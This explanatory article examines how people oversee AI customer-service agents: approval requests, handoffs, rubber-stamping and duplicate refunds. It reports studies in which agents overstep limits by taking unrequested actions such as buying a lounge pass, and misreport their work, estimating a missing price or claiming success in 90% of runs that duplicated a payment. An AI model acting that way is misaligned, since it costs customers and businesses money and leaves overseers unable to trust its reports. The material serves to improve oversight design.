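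In a hospital, the doctor who is leaving can correct a mistake in the readback. An AI agent is usually no longer in the conversation when the representative joins, so the best person to read back to is the customer. In the coffee-machine case, the representative might write, "I can see that the refund window closed 12 days ago and that our assistant said an exception was likely. Is that right?" The customer only has to say yes, which is much less work than telling the story again. If the package omits the hint about an exception, the customer will probably mention it, and the representative can check the transcript before deciding.

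### Full transcript or summary?

The argument for summaries is that they save reading time. Intercom's *Fin is now in the inbox* argues that support teams waste minutes scrolling through messages to catch up, though it doesn't measure how many. A transcript takes longer to read, but it can't omit or invent a promise, except through speech-to-text errors.

A rough calculation shows how the two trade off. Suppose that a conversation runs to 1,200 words and its summary to 120. At 240 words a minute, the transcript takes five minutes to read and the summary takes 30 seconds. A representative costs the shop $0.60 a minute. When a summary hides something important, the shop loses $90 on average in extra contacts and goodwill payments. The summary is worth using if:

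```
extra omissions per handoff < time saved × cost per minute / cost of an omission
                            < 4.5 × $0.60 / $90
                            < 0.03
```

So the shop would do better with summaries as long as they cause fewer than three extra costly omissions per 100 handoffs. Only the extra omissions count, because a representative who hurries through a 1,200-word transcript will miss things too. The formula also leaves out the customer's time, and the customer would wait four and a half minutes longer for her to finish the transcript.

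The summary should easily meet that test for a question about delivery times, where the agent has probably promised nothing, but it may well fail for a refund exception. If overlooking the hint costs the shop the full $480, the limit falls to about one omission in 180 handoffs.

The five fields for the phone call would also work at the top of a chat, with the full transcript underneath, so she wouldn't have to choose between reading everything and trusting the summary. The promise field should quote the agent's exact words and link to the message they came from, because a paraphrase can change "likely" to "approved" or leave it out. She could then check that one message in a few seconds. If the field is empty, it is less reliable, because the model that fills it in may not classify a hint as a promise. For refund exceptions, she should at least skim the agent's messages before she says no.

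## What does the approver of a single action not see?

A representative who takes over a conversation can read it from the beginning. An approver often sees only a question and a few fields, by design. If the finance manager had to read 1,200 words before deciding on the coffee machine, she might as well handle the conversation herself. But to decide quickly, she has to depend on whoever chose the facts she sees.

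The approver can make the wrong decision because she lacks a fact, because the request presents the facts misleadingly, or because the facts have changed since the agent asked for approval.

### What Fin shows the approver

According to Intercom's help pages, the contents of a Fin approval request depend on whether it goes to the inbox, to Slack or, by webhook, to a company's own software:

| | Inbox card | Slack notice | Webhook |
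|---|---|---|---|
| The company's question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Results of earlier look-ups | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Customer details | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Messages | The card is a note in the conversation | Recent ones | Recent ones |
| Way to reach the full conversation | Scroll up | "View in Inbox" button | Conversation ID |

A teammate in the inbox can easily check what the agent has said, but a manager in Slack has to press a button to open the conversation. If the Slack notice shows only the last five messages and the agent hinted at an exception eight messages ago, she won't see the hint unless she presses it.

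Intercom's *Human-in-the-loop approvals via API* suggests using the webhook to forward questions to legal or finance teams that don't use Intercom. These teams may well have the authority to grant an exception, but they have the least access to the conversation. Their company's own software would have to show them more, for instance by fetching the transcript with the conversation ID.

Like the question, the approver's answer is narrow. According to Intercom's *Submit human input to a Fin Procedure HITL step*, a reply through the API consists of an ID for the step and a value for every field the company set up in advance. If the only field is "Approved", the manager can't reply "check the delivery date first". Perrott lists dropdowns among the available formats, so a company could offer "Approve", "Refuse" and "Need more information", and give the Procedure a branch for each.

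### Missing facts

Suppose the manager gets this request in Slack: "The refund window closed 12 days ago. Can I refund $480?" She refuses because that is the policy.

The request leaves out the agent's hint that an exception was likely. It also contains an error, though nothing in it looks wrong. The shop counts its 30 days from delivery, but the agent's look-up returned the date of purchase, 42 days ago. The machine arrived two weeks after the customer ordered it, so the customer has had it for only 28 days and the shop owes them a refund without any exception.

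A link to the full conversation would help with the hint, but it might not help with the date, because the customer and the agent may never have discussed delivery. For the date, the manager needs the order record next to the request, with both dates on it.

According to AWS, a common mistake is to show reviewers only the proposed action. It recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before sending the request, and letting the reviewer open them where she approves or refuses the action. The key facts should stand out, because few managers will read raw logs.

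An experiment with AI reviewers shows why the source records matter. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers put errors into drafts about company accounts and had a language model check the drafts. The model could look up a limited number of lines in the original accounts. It caught none of the errors without a look-up, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may catch some errors without the records if a figure looks odd, but nothing would look odd about a purchase date given in place of a delivery date.

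*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) also provides some evidence from human reviewers, who used an assistant that gave them citations as they checked whether cases met a court's requirements. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked 24% to 34% faster. They were reviewing court cases rather than an agent's actions, but the task of checking a claim against a record is similar.

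*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of what an approval request should contain. Eighty volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 actions proposed by an office agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

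The researchers gave each group of 20 people a different version of the request:

| What the approver saw | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

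The last version had a sentence stating what the action would do, given the earlier steps, with links to the records behind it. It did best, but its lead over the full log is uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points better, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 actions with this version and seven of 30 with the full log.

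More information also made people slightly more likely to refuse actions they should have allowed. This would matter a lot to a shop where most refunds are fine. Applying the study's rates to 1,000 refunds of $480, of which 3% are wrong, gives:

```
                     Bad refunds paid       Good refunds refused
Short description    30 × 55.0% = 16.5      970 ×  8.3% =  81
Full log             30 × 32.5% =  9.75     970 × 12.5% = 121
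```

The full log would save the shop about $3,240 in bad refunds. The extra 22 seconds per request would cost about $740 if the manager's time is worth $2 a minute. The manager would also refuse 40 more customers who were owed refunds, so the log is worth using only if each wrong refusal costs the shop less than about $62.

The gap in permitted actions probably overstates the problem, because it comes from only five decisions out of 120, and people who expect half of the requests to be bad are likely to refuse more often than a manager who rarely sees a bad one. But a company that measures only the bad refunds it stops would miss any legitimate refunds its managers refuse.

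### How the request presents the decision

Even an approver who has all the relevant facts can be influenced by how someone else presents them. In Fin, this can happen through the wording of the company's question. A manager who reads "Can I refund $480 outside the window?" may think about applying the policy, but if she reads "We told this customer an exception was likely. Should we make one?" she may think about keeping a promise. She might well answer the two questions differently, even if both are accurate.

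The agent's account of its work can also mislead the approver. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the attempts, it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated one. Only three of the participants noticed.

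In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw the steps as a flowchart, but 65% when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two displays were used with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with links to the agent's records in a new display. People took just under four minutes per answer with either the new display or the old one. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old, too small a difference to mean much with 12 people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

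A refund request could easily have the same effect. A list reading "Identity checked, order found, policy checked", with a green tick beside each item, makes the agent look thorough even if it applied the policy to the wrong date. The request would be better if it also showed "Delivery date: not checked". Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar, and they also want the request to take the exact action from the software's records instead of the agent's description.

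Source records help here too, because the manager can compare the request with them. But the records don't add options when the request offers too few, such as $480 or nothing. Four of the 12 participants in the first web-browsing study wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval.

Letting the approver edit an action's details, as Amazon's return of control does, solves this problem. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording such edits. In its refund example, a reviewer changes the amount of a credit and records the reason. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to approve it. The second approval is sensible because an approver could otherwise use an edit to exceed her authority. The proposal includes no measurements of whether editing improves decisions.

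In Fin, a company could partly address this with a dropdown offering "Full refund", "Half" and "None". The workflow would calculate the amount from the order, so the manager couldn't mistype it.

### Facts that change during the wait

The request the manager receives describes the situation at the moment the agent paused. In the standalone version of Fin, the company can set the wait to a minute or longer, with no upper limit. On Intercom's helpdesk, a company can also pause the timer outside office hours, so a request sent on Friday evening may still be open on Monday.

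The customer can keep writing while the refund waits for approval. Suppose they get tired of waiting, ask their bank to reverse the $480 charge, and tell Fin so in the chat. Perrott describes the Slack notice as updating when someone answers or the time runs out, so the manager may well be looking only at messages sent before the customer mentioned the bank. If she approves the refund, the customer could get the money twice.

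Showing better records beside the request wouldn't prevent this if the software copied them when it sent the request. Looking up the order again just before the refund runs may not be enough either, because the bank's reversal is a separate transaction. The software also has to check for disputed charges, other credits, and any messages the customer has sent since the request.

Hossain and colleagues recommend another check whenever the details of an action change after review. A shop would have to choose which changes count. A different amount, order or card should lead to a new request, but a "thanks!" from the customer shouldn't, or the manager will soon get tired of answering the same question.

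### How closely approvers look

All of these remedies depend on the approver reading the request. Most of the evidence on whether approvers do comes from coding agents, which may ask a programmer for permission dozens of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if 3% of a shop's proposed refunds were wrong, a finance manager who judged every one correctly would also approve 97%.

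Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the shop with 1,000 refunds, the manager had to catch about 14% of the errors for approval to cover its cost. A manager who did as badly as the testers would lose the shop a little money.

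A manager approving refunds may well do better than the testers, who had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. A refund is also easier to understand than a computer command. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But these factors don't explain as easily why the testers did worse during long sessions, and a manager with a long queue of refunds could easily do the same.

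The approver sees even less when the request is uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents with agents that work on people's files, including coding agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval requests in current products show a command on a single line. The most informative displays appear only for file edits and whole plans.

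Approvers' habits also change over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality.

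People who carefully review an agent's output may still approve its actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did so more often than other developers, so warning approvers about the dangers may not be enough.

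In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A manager may likewise have approved the last 50 refunds because they were right, or because the manager was in a hurry. A company should be wary of treating a long run of approvals as a reason to stop requiring them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied more ordinary tasks with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

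One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent a total of 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Only 32% approved the lounge pass, while 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. People seem to check more carefully when money is involved, which is mildly encouraging for refunds. However, the participants imagined spending their own money, while a finance manager spends the company's.

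### A few well-chosen requests

AWS warns that sending every action to a person for approval leads to rubber-stamping. The obvious solution is to send fewer, and Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users of its coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Plans come up less often and give the user more to judge. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more mistakes.

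Yan's study gives a reason not to judge oversight by the number of approval requests alone. A second group of 35 people first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They then received an average of 10.9 approval requests instead of 18. But when the assistant asked to do something they had not requested, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action.

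Some of the strictest people had chosen "never", so these figures exclude them. Their absence can't explain much of the difference for spending, where 31 of the 35 chose "ask". Among those 31, 61% approved the lounge pass, about twice the share in the first group.

In a third group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven unrequested ones. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, so filtering out the harmless requests didn't make them more suspicious of the rest. All three groups saw the same short descriptions. A shorter queue gives the approver more time for each request, but the description still has to include enough information for her to judge the action.

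A company therefore has to improve its approval requests as well as reduce their number. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions into those the agent can take alone, those it must tell someone about, and those that need approval. The division depends on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can reverse it. Before a person sees any requests, software removes those that break the rules. In the coffee-machine shop, ordinary refunds inside the window could go through without the manager's approval, while exceptions would go to the manager with the order record and the agent's promise attached.

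Hossain and colleagues tested a software monitor that works without a human approver. It recorded where each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction or that it had too little evidence to judge. With the monitor, forbidden actions went through in six of one agent's 120 test runs, down from 52. The agent also completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 100 instead of 104 out of 120. The researchers suggest sending cases with too little evidence to a person, along with a statement of what is missing, instead of blocking them.

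This would work well in the coffee machine case. If the software has both dates, it can confirm that the customer is still inside the window, and the manager doesn't need to see the request. If the delivery date is missing, she gets a question she can usefully answer: "There is no delivery date for this order. Can you find one?"

The shop can use Anthropic's method to check whether she is still reading the requests. It would occasionally add one with a known error, such as a refund for the wrong order, and make sure that the software never carries it out. These tests would show the shop how many errors she catches, which it can't learn from her approval rate.

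## What happens when an approval turns into a handoff?

The AI agent stays in the conversation only if someone answers its approval request. If the manager takes over instead, or the time limit passes, the customer ends up with a representative, and the prepared refund may still be waiting for a decision.

### The five states

Fin's documentation covers each way out of the pause. Under its rules, the coffee-machine conversation can be in five states:

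| State | How it starts | Who replies to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in charge | The customer writes to Fin | Fin |
| Paused for approval | The Procedure reaches the approval step | Nobody |
| Resumed | The approver answers yes or no | Fin |
| Taken over | The approver presses "Take over" | The approver |
| Expired | The time limit passes without an answer | Fin sends one last message, then a representative replies |

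The customer can't end the pause. According to Perrott, Fin waits until an employee acts or the time limit passes, and messages from the customer don't extend the limit. Customers can normally get a representative by asking for one, but if they write "can I just talk to a person?" during the pause, Fin doesn't reply. An employee would have to notice the message and take over. A company can reduce the harm by having Fin explain, before the pause, how long the check might take and how else to reach someone.

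A takeover gives the conversation to the person who pressed the button rather than to a team. If the finance manager presses it because the customer seems upset, she has to finish the customer-service conversation, including any question about a late delivery. She may prefer to pass it on to a representative. A manager who answers through the company's own software may not be able to take over, since Intercom accepts only field values from that software.

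When an approval request expires, Fin sends a message the company wrote in advance, such as "I'm passing this to the team." It then leaves the conversation and assigns it to a team, a teammate or a workflow. If someone has deleted or archived the workflow by then, the conversation goes to the team in the handoff settings. The message can include data Fin looked up earlier. An order number would be useful, but a company that also shows its approvers a customer's risk score should keep the score out of the message.

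A takeover or an expiry ends the Procedure. It doesn't resume where it paused, even if the conversation goes to a workflow that later starts Fin again.

### When the clock starts

A customer can wait much longer than the company's measurements show. Companies often set a target for how quickly staff must reply, and Intercom can exclude the time a conversation spends in the "bot inbox", where Fin's conversations stay. If a company turns on both the bot inbox and this exclusion, the wait for approval doesn't count toward the target.

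Suppose the shop allows two hours for an approval and has a 30-minute target for staff replies. Nobody answers the approval request, so it expires, and a representative writes to the customer 20 minutes later. The shop has met its target because the 30 minutes began when the request expired, but the customer has waited two hours and 20 minutes.

Passing the request between managers doesn't start the clock either. The bot inbox also turns off reminders about unresponsive teammates, whether or not the company excludes bot time from its targets. Without the bot inbox, clocks and reminders work as they do for any other conversation.

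Perrott recommends turning on both settings, because Fin's work then doesn't use up the time staff have to reply. This is fair to a representative who has just received the conversation. But the company should also measure the time from the customer's last unanswered message, which includes the time the request spent with the manager.

A takeover also starts the clock, but a company's custom workflow for starting it may not run, because such workflows react to a change of team and a takeover changes only the individual assignee. Perrott advises relying on the built-in exclusion setting or having the team apply the target by hand.

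### A takeover that counts as a resolution

Fin records a takeover as an "assumed resolution" and an expired request as a handoff. In both cases, a person finishes the conversation.

Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that an assumed resolution usually means Fin answered and the customer left without asking for more help. That assumption is reasonable when a customer asks about opening hours and then closes the chat, but much less so when a manager has taken over in the middle of a refund.

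Suppose the coffee-machine shop has 1,000 conversations in a month. Fin finishes 600 without any employee and hands over 300 in the ordinary way. The other 100 reach the approval step, where managers answer 70, take over 20 and let 10 expire. If the customers are satisfied and the reported rate includes every assumed resolution, the shop gets these figures:

```
Reported resolution rate        (600 + 70 + 20) / 1,000 = 69%
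Fin finished the conversation   (600 + 70) / 1,000      = 67%
No employee was involved        600 / 1,000             = 60%
```

If the manager presses "Take over" just before the time limit, Fin records a resolution, but if she misses the limit by a minute and picks up the same conversation from the team's queue, Fin records a handoff. A shop that judged its managers by the resolution rate would encourage them to take over requests they had no time to deal with.

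The label may also affect the bill. Fin charges $0.99 per resolution and counts one when a conversation reaches the assumed or confirmed state, which suggests the shop would pay $19.80 for the 20 takeovers. But Sher also says that a resolution requires an actual answer from Fin, and "I need to check with a teammate" is hardly an answer. Fin doesn't bill takeovers after "Ask for input" requests as resolutions, which also suggests the shop wouldn't be charged for these 20.

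It is also unclear whether a company is charged when an approval request expires. Sher lists a $0.99 charge for a Procedure that ends in a handoff the company has configured, and no charge for a Procedure that fails to complete. An expired request fits both descriptions. The amounts are small, and a company can check whether it was charged by opening the conversations behind its charges in Fin's performance report.

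Customers have objected to this way of counting. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, bosbeest asks why a teammate would ever write to a customer in the same chat except to solve the problem. Intercom replied and corrected a statement from one of its own events. It said that a teammate's message after Fin's answer doesn't stop the conversation from counting as a resolution unless the customer also asks for more help.

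Intercom removes a resolution if the customer later returns to the conversation for further help. This corrects the count when the customer is still unhappy, but rarely when a manager has taken over and solved the problem, because a customer whose refund has arrived has no reason to come back. Conversations that the manager handled well could therefore still be counted as Fin's resolutions.

In the standalone version of Fin, approval-step reporting covers emails but not chats, according to Fin's help page. The company's own log should therefore record how each request ended (answered, taken over or expired) and who wrote the last message to the customer.

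### What happens to the refund

A representative who joins after a takeover needs to know whether the $480 refund can still go through without her, which depends on where the request was waiting.

With Fin's own approval step, the refund comes later in the Procedure, so a takeover or an expiry effectively cancels it by ending the Procedure first. Perrott doesn't describe any way to pass the prepared refund to the representative for one-click approval. The representative can see Fin's question in the conversation, but she has to issue the refund herself.

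Fin accepts only the first answer to a request. If the company's own software sends a later one, Intercom rejects it with a "409 Conflict" error. Intercom tells programmers that a 409 means their original response has already gone through, but the same page explains that it can also mean a teammate answered first elsewhere. Software that treats every 409 as a success could tell the finance manager that her approval counted when a colleague had already refused the refund.

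An approval request can stay open after the Procedure ends if another system handles the approval. Perrott's *Using the Wait for Webhook tool in Fin Procedures* describes a step in which Fin gives an outside system a callback address and waits for the result. One suggested use is a refund that an internal team has to approve. If the wait expires, Fin hands over the conversation, but nothing in that process signals the outside system to stop. If that system also pays the refund, a manager who approves it an hour later will still send the customer $480.

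Builders need a simulation to test the expiry, because an ordinary preview continues immediately with default values instead of waiting for a real callback. Procedures that return to the same waiting step also reuse the same callback address, so a late answer to the first request might count as the answer to the second. Including a separate request number in every message would let the company's software tell the answers apart.

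The manager's approval that a company can build in Agentforce has the same weakness, because the refund request is a separate record with its own approval process. When a supervisor uses "Transfer to Rep", the request stays open unless the company has added a step to the outbound flow that closes it. Stripe's approval requests are also separate from the customer's conversation, so a company should assume they stay open after a handoff.

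An expired request can also stay in the approver's list after the process has stopped waiting for an answer, as can happen in Power Automate, Microsoft's tool for automating office tasks. In an older forum thread started by yoshihirok, *I want to know how to cancel the approval request*, one reply says the process can't cancel a pending approval, and another user complains about having to answer each expired one by hand. HubSite 365's *Power Automate* (2026) reports a demonstration of a custom clean-up for these "orphaned approvals", so companies were still working around the problem this year. A manager who approves an orphaned refund request may reasonably believe that the customer will get the money.

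### Paid twice or not at all

Suppose the agent asks for approval of the $480 refund at 14:00. At 14:20, a representative takes over because the customer is getting impatient. The finance manager doesn't know this, and she approves the request at 14:40. The amount the customer receives depends on what the representative does and on whether the old request can still pay:

| | The old request can still pay | The old request can no longer pay |
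|---|---|---|
| The representative issues a refund | $960 | $480 |
| The representative leaves it to the manager | $480 | $0 |

The representative can make a sensible choice and still get the wrong result if she learned the process in a different system. If she is used to Fin's approval step, she will issue the refund herself, and if the new system keeps the original request open, the customer is paid twice. If she is used to a separate approval process, she will tell the customer that a manager has the request, but in Fin nobody will issue the refund.

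A payment system that blocks refunds totaling more than the original charge would prevent the $960 payout if both refunds went to the same card, but not if a representative gave the customer $480 in store credit before the manager approved the card refund.

Looking up the order first doesn't solve this, because at 14:25 the order shows no refund whether the old request is dead or about to be approved. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves a general version of this problem for requests that seem to have failed but are still on their way. A person who will always retry if the first request is dead must do so at some point. If the first request is still alive and arrives after that point, both go through. Checking before retrying is therefore safe only if there is a known limit to how late the first request can arrive.

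Li also tested this with nine language models and simulated services for billing, email and other office tasks. In some runs, a request appeared to time out but took effect 90 seconds later. The six leading models duplicated the action in 56% of these runs, often after checking and finding nothing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before trying again produced a duplicate. Across the whole study, agents reported success in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

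The solution that worked best was an *idempotency key*, an identifier that a program sends with a request so that the receiving system carries it out only once. In a comparison of four models, letting every service accept such a key reduced duplicates in the delayed runs from 61% to 9%. No duplicates occurred in the 432 cases where the agent reused the original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the second attempt.

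These delays came from a network rather than a slow manager, but they cause the same problem for a payment system that receives two requests for one refund. An approval might take a weekend instead of 90 seconds, so waiting it out is even less practical. However, the shop can look up a pending approval and cancel it, which it can't do with a request lost in a network.

In the coffee-machine case, the shop could give the refund one request number when the agent first prepares it. The same number would then go with the approval, the conversation and any payment:

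```
14:00  Agent asks for approval       R-118 is open
14:20  Representative takes over     R-118 changes from open to cancelled
14:25  Representative pays $480      Payment uses the key R-118
14:40  Manager tries to approve      Rejected, because R-118 is cancelled
```

The number R-118 prevents a second payment even if the cancellation fails, because the payment system recognizes it and returns the record of the first refund instead of paying again. But the number doesn't ensure that anyone sends the first refund. The cancellation tells the representative that the refund still needs to be sent, provided that they see it: "The agent's refund request is cancelled. No money has been sent."

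The manager might also approve the refund just as the representative takes over. The software should therefore let the request change from "open" only once, to either "approved" or "cancelled". If the approval comes first, the representative should see a message that the refund is on its way. If she misses the message and pays anyway, the shared number still prevents a second refund.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system stores each key for 24 hours by default. If the representative pays on Friday evening and the manager approves the old request on Monday, the key from the first payment will have expired. The same design calculates the key from some of the request's details. If those include the amount, a $240 refund from the representative and a $480 refund from the manager would have different keys, and the customer could get $720. Using a permanent request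 number as the key avoids both problems, as long as the payment system stores it for longer than any approval can take.

Cancelling a request on the manager's screen won't stop a refund if the payment software doesn't check for the cancellation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found that two widely used toolkits for building agents carry out an approved action without rechecking the approval. He recommends a permission that expires, works only once and covers one exact action. The payment system would use up the permission at the same moment it issued the refund. If a person took over the conversation before then, the permission could be withdrawn, and any later attempt to use it would fail.

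*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) compares two ways to handle approvals that go out of date. The software can check the facts again when the answer arrives, or it can reserve what the action needs while the person decides. In a simulation of transfers from shared budgets, checking again prevented overspending, but other transfers had always used up the money before the approval arrived. When the money was reserved, every approved transfer went ahead.

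The shop would reserve the order's refund for the agent's request. If the representative then tried to pay the $480 without closing that request, the payment system would refuse and show it to her. She would have to cancel the request first, which would release the reservation. This is stricter than a shared number because she finds out about the other request before she promises the customer anything. It also adds a new risk, since nobody can refund the order if the takeover fails to release the reservation.

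### Returning to the agent

After the manager answers, the conversation normally goes back to Fin. But if the company doesn't have the bot inbox and an employee already had the conversation before the approval step, it goes back to that employee.

Returning a conversation to the AI after a person has taken over is harder. In the Intercom forum post *Allow agents to bring Fin back into a conversation after assignee*, Golan (2025) asked for a button to reactivate Fin once a person had dealt with the difficult part. No such button existed, and the recommended workaround was to build a reusable workflow that teammates could start from the inbox.

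Other products differ on whether a conversation can return to the AI agent. In the helpdesk software BoldDesk, nobody can assign a conversation back to the agent after an employee has manually taken it over. Converso's *Human handover* describes how an employee can return the conversation to the agent while the customer is still chatting. This would suit a customer whose refund is settled but who still wants to know about a late delivery.

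Handing the conversation back to Fin also risks a second refund. Suppose the representative grants the $480 and brings back Fin, and the customer asks, "So when do I get my refund?" Fin's old Procedure has ended, so this question could start a new one. If the order record doesn't show the representative's refund yet, Fin may ask the manager to approve another $480. The new run needs to find R-118 and its result before it prepares anything. It also needs a record of what the representative promised, since context can get lost in this direction too.

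In UiPath, the developer settles the return in advance by choosing "Continue" or "End" for each answer a person can give. A sensible setup for the coffee machine would have three answers:

| Manager's answer | Setting | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Continue | The agent issues the refund and tells the customer |
| Refuse | Continue | The agent explains the refusal |
| I'll handle it | End | A representative takes the conversation |

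After a refusal, the agent has nothing left to carry out, but the customer is still waiting for an answer, which the agent can't give if "End" has stopped it. "End" also doesn't hand off the conversation by itself. UiPath describes it only as terminating the agent, so the company has to build the step that gives the conversation to a representative and cancels the refund request.

UiPath can also store a person's decision and reuse it in comparable cases without asking again. The developer should be careful about reusing the $480 exception this way. The manager may have agreed only because the agent had already raised this customer's hopes, and the next customer with a late refund may look comparable even if the agent promised them nothing.

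## How well do agents judge when a person is needed?

An AI agent that decides when to hand over a conversation can make a *needless transfer*, handing over a conversation it could have finished properly, or a *missed transfer*, keeping one that a representative should have taken. The shop's agent makes a needless transfer if it hands over a customer who only wants to know when a coffee machine will arrive. It misses a transfer if it refuses a late refund without offering to connect the customer to a person who could make an exception.

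The handoff rate, meaning the share of conversations that the agent transfers, can't tell these errors apart because they cancel out:

```
transfers = conversations that need a person
            − missed transfers + needless transfers
```

Suppose that 200 of the shop's 1,000 conversations in a month need a person. Three different agents might handle them like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
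|---|---|---|---|
| Correct transfers | 180 | 80 | 95 |
| Needless transfers | 20 | 120 | 5 |
| Missed transfers | 20 | 120 | 105 |
| Handoff rate | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Agents A and B have the same handoff rate, but B makes six times as many mistakes. Agent C has the lowest handoff rate, which would look best in a sales presentation, but it fails more than half of the customers who need a person.

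Needless transfers are fairly easy to count because representatives see those conversations and can mark them. Missed transfers are among the conversations the agent handled alone, which no employee has read, so the shop has to review a sample of those conversations to find them.

### Grading the decision itself

In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) grade an agent's decision by judging separately, from a transcript, whether the situation called for a transfer and whether the agent made one. Under their rule, the agent should transfer once the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds a new question, requirement or relevant fact doesn't count toward the three. To judge whether the agent made a transfer, they consider only its last reply. Opening a ticket for a human specialist counts as a transfer, but giving the customer a phone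 number doesn't.

Their test set has 286 customer-support dialogues:

| | Agent transferred | Agent didn't transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule called for a transfer | 74 (correct) | 69 (missed) |
| Rule didn't call for one | 70 (needless) | 73 (correct) |

The agents transferred 144 of these conversations, and the rule called for 143 transfers, but the agents made the wrong choice in 139 conversations. A handoff rate close to the correct one therefore doesn't show that agents transfer the right conversations. Mazza and Levi balanced the set on purpose, so these results don't estimate how often real agents go wrong.

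The set tests software that checks transcripts, which is hard to build. When Mazza and Levi gave three inexpensive models the policy and asked for a verdict, the models were right 56%, 66% and 69% of the time. A grader that called every decision correct would have scored 51%. SCOPE breaks the policy into smaller questions for the model and combines the answers with ordinary code, which raised the three scores to 82%, 89% and 95%. Two stronger models from the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 89% and 78% without SCOPE.

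Even a grader that is right 95% of the time can overcount missed transfers when they are rare. Agent A keeps 800 conversations and should have transferred 20 of them. If the grader is 95% accurate both on those 20 and on the other 780, it would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 39. The shop would see 58 flags and might conclude that its agent misses almost three times as many transfers as it does. An employee could still use the flags to find 19 of the 20 missed transfers by reading 58 transcripts instead of 800.

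The rule also doesn't cover every case that needs a person. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never arrived. The second time, the customer adds that the tracking page now shows a signed delivery. Because this is new information, the message doesn't count as a repeat, and the agent is right under the rule not to transfer the conversation. Many shops would still want a person to handle a disputed delivery. The coffee-machine customer, who needs someone with the authority to make an exception, might ask only once.

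### What simulated customers can test

The best-known tests of customer-service agents score the outcome of a task instead of the decision to transfer the customer to a human. Later tests followed the design of τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer of an airline or an online shop, and the agent uses tools to look up and change bookings or orders under a written policy. One tool transfers the customer to a human. The agent must get the customer's confirmation before making certain changes. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent succeeds only if the database ends up as expected.

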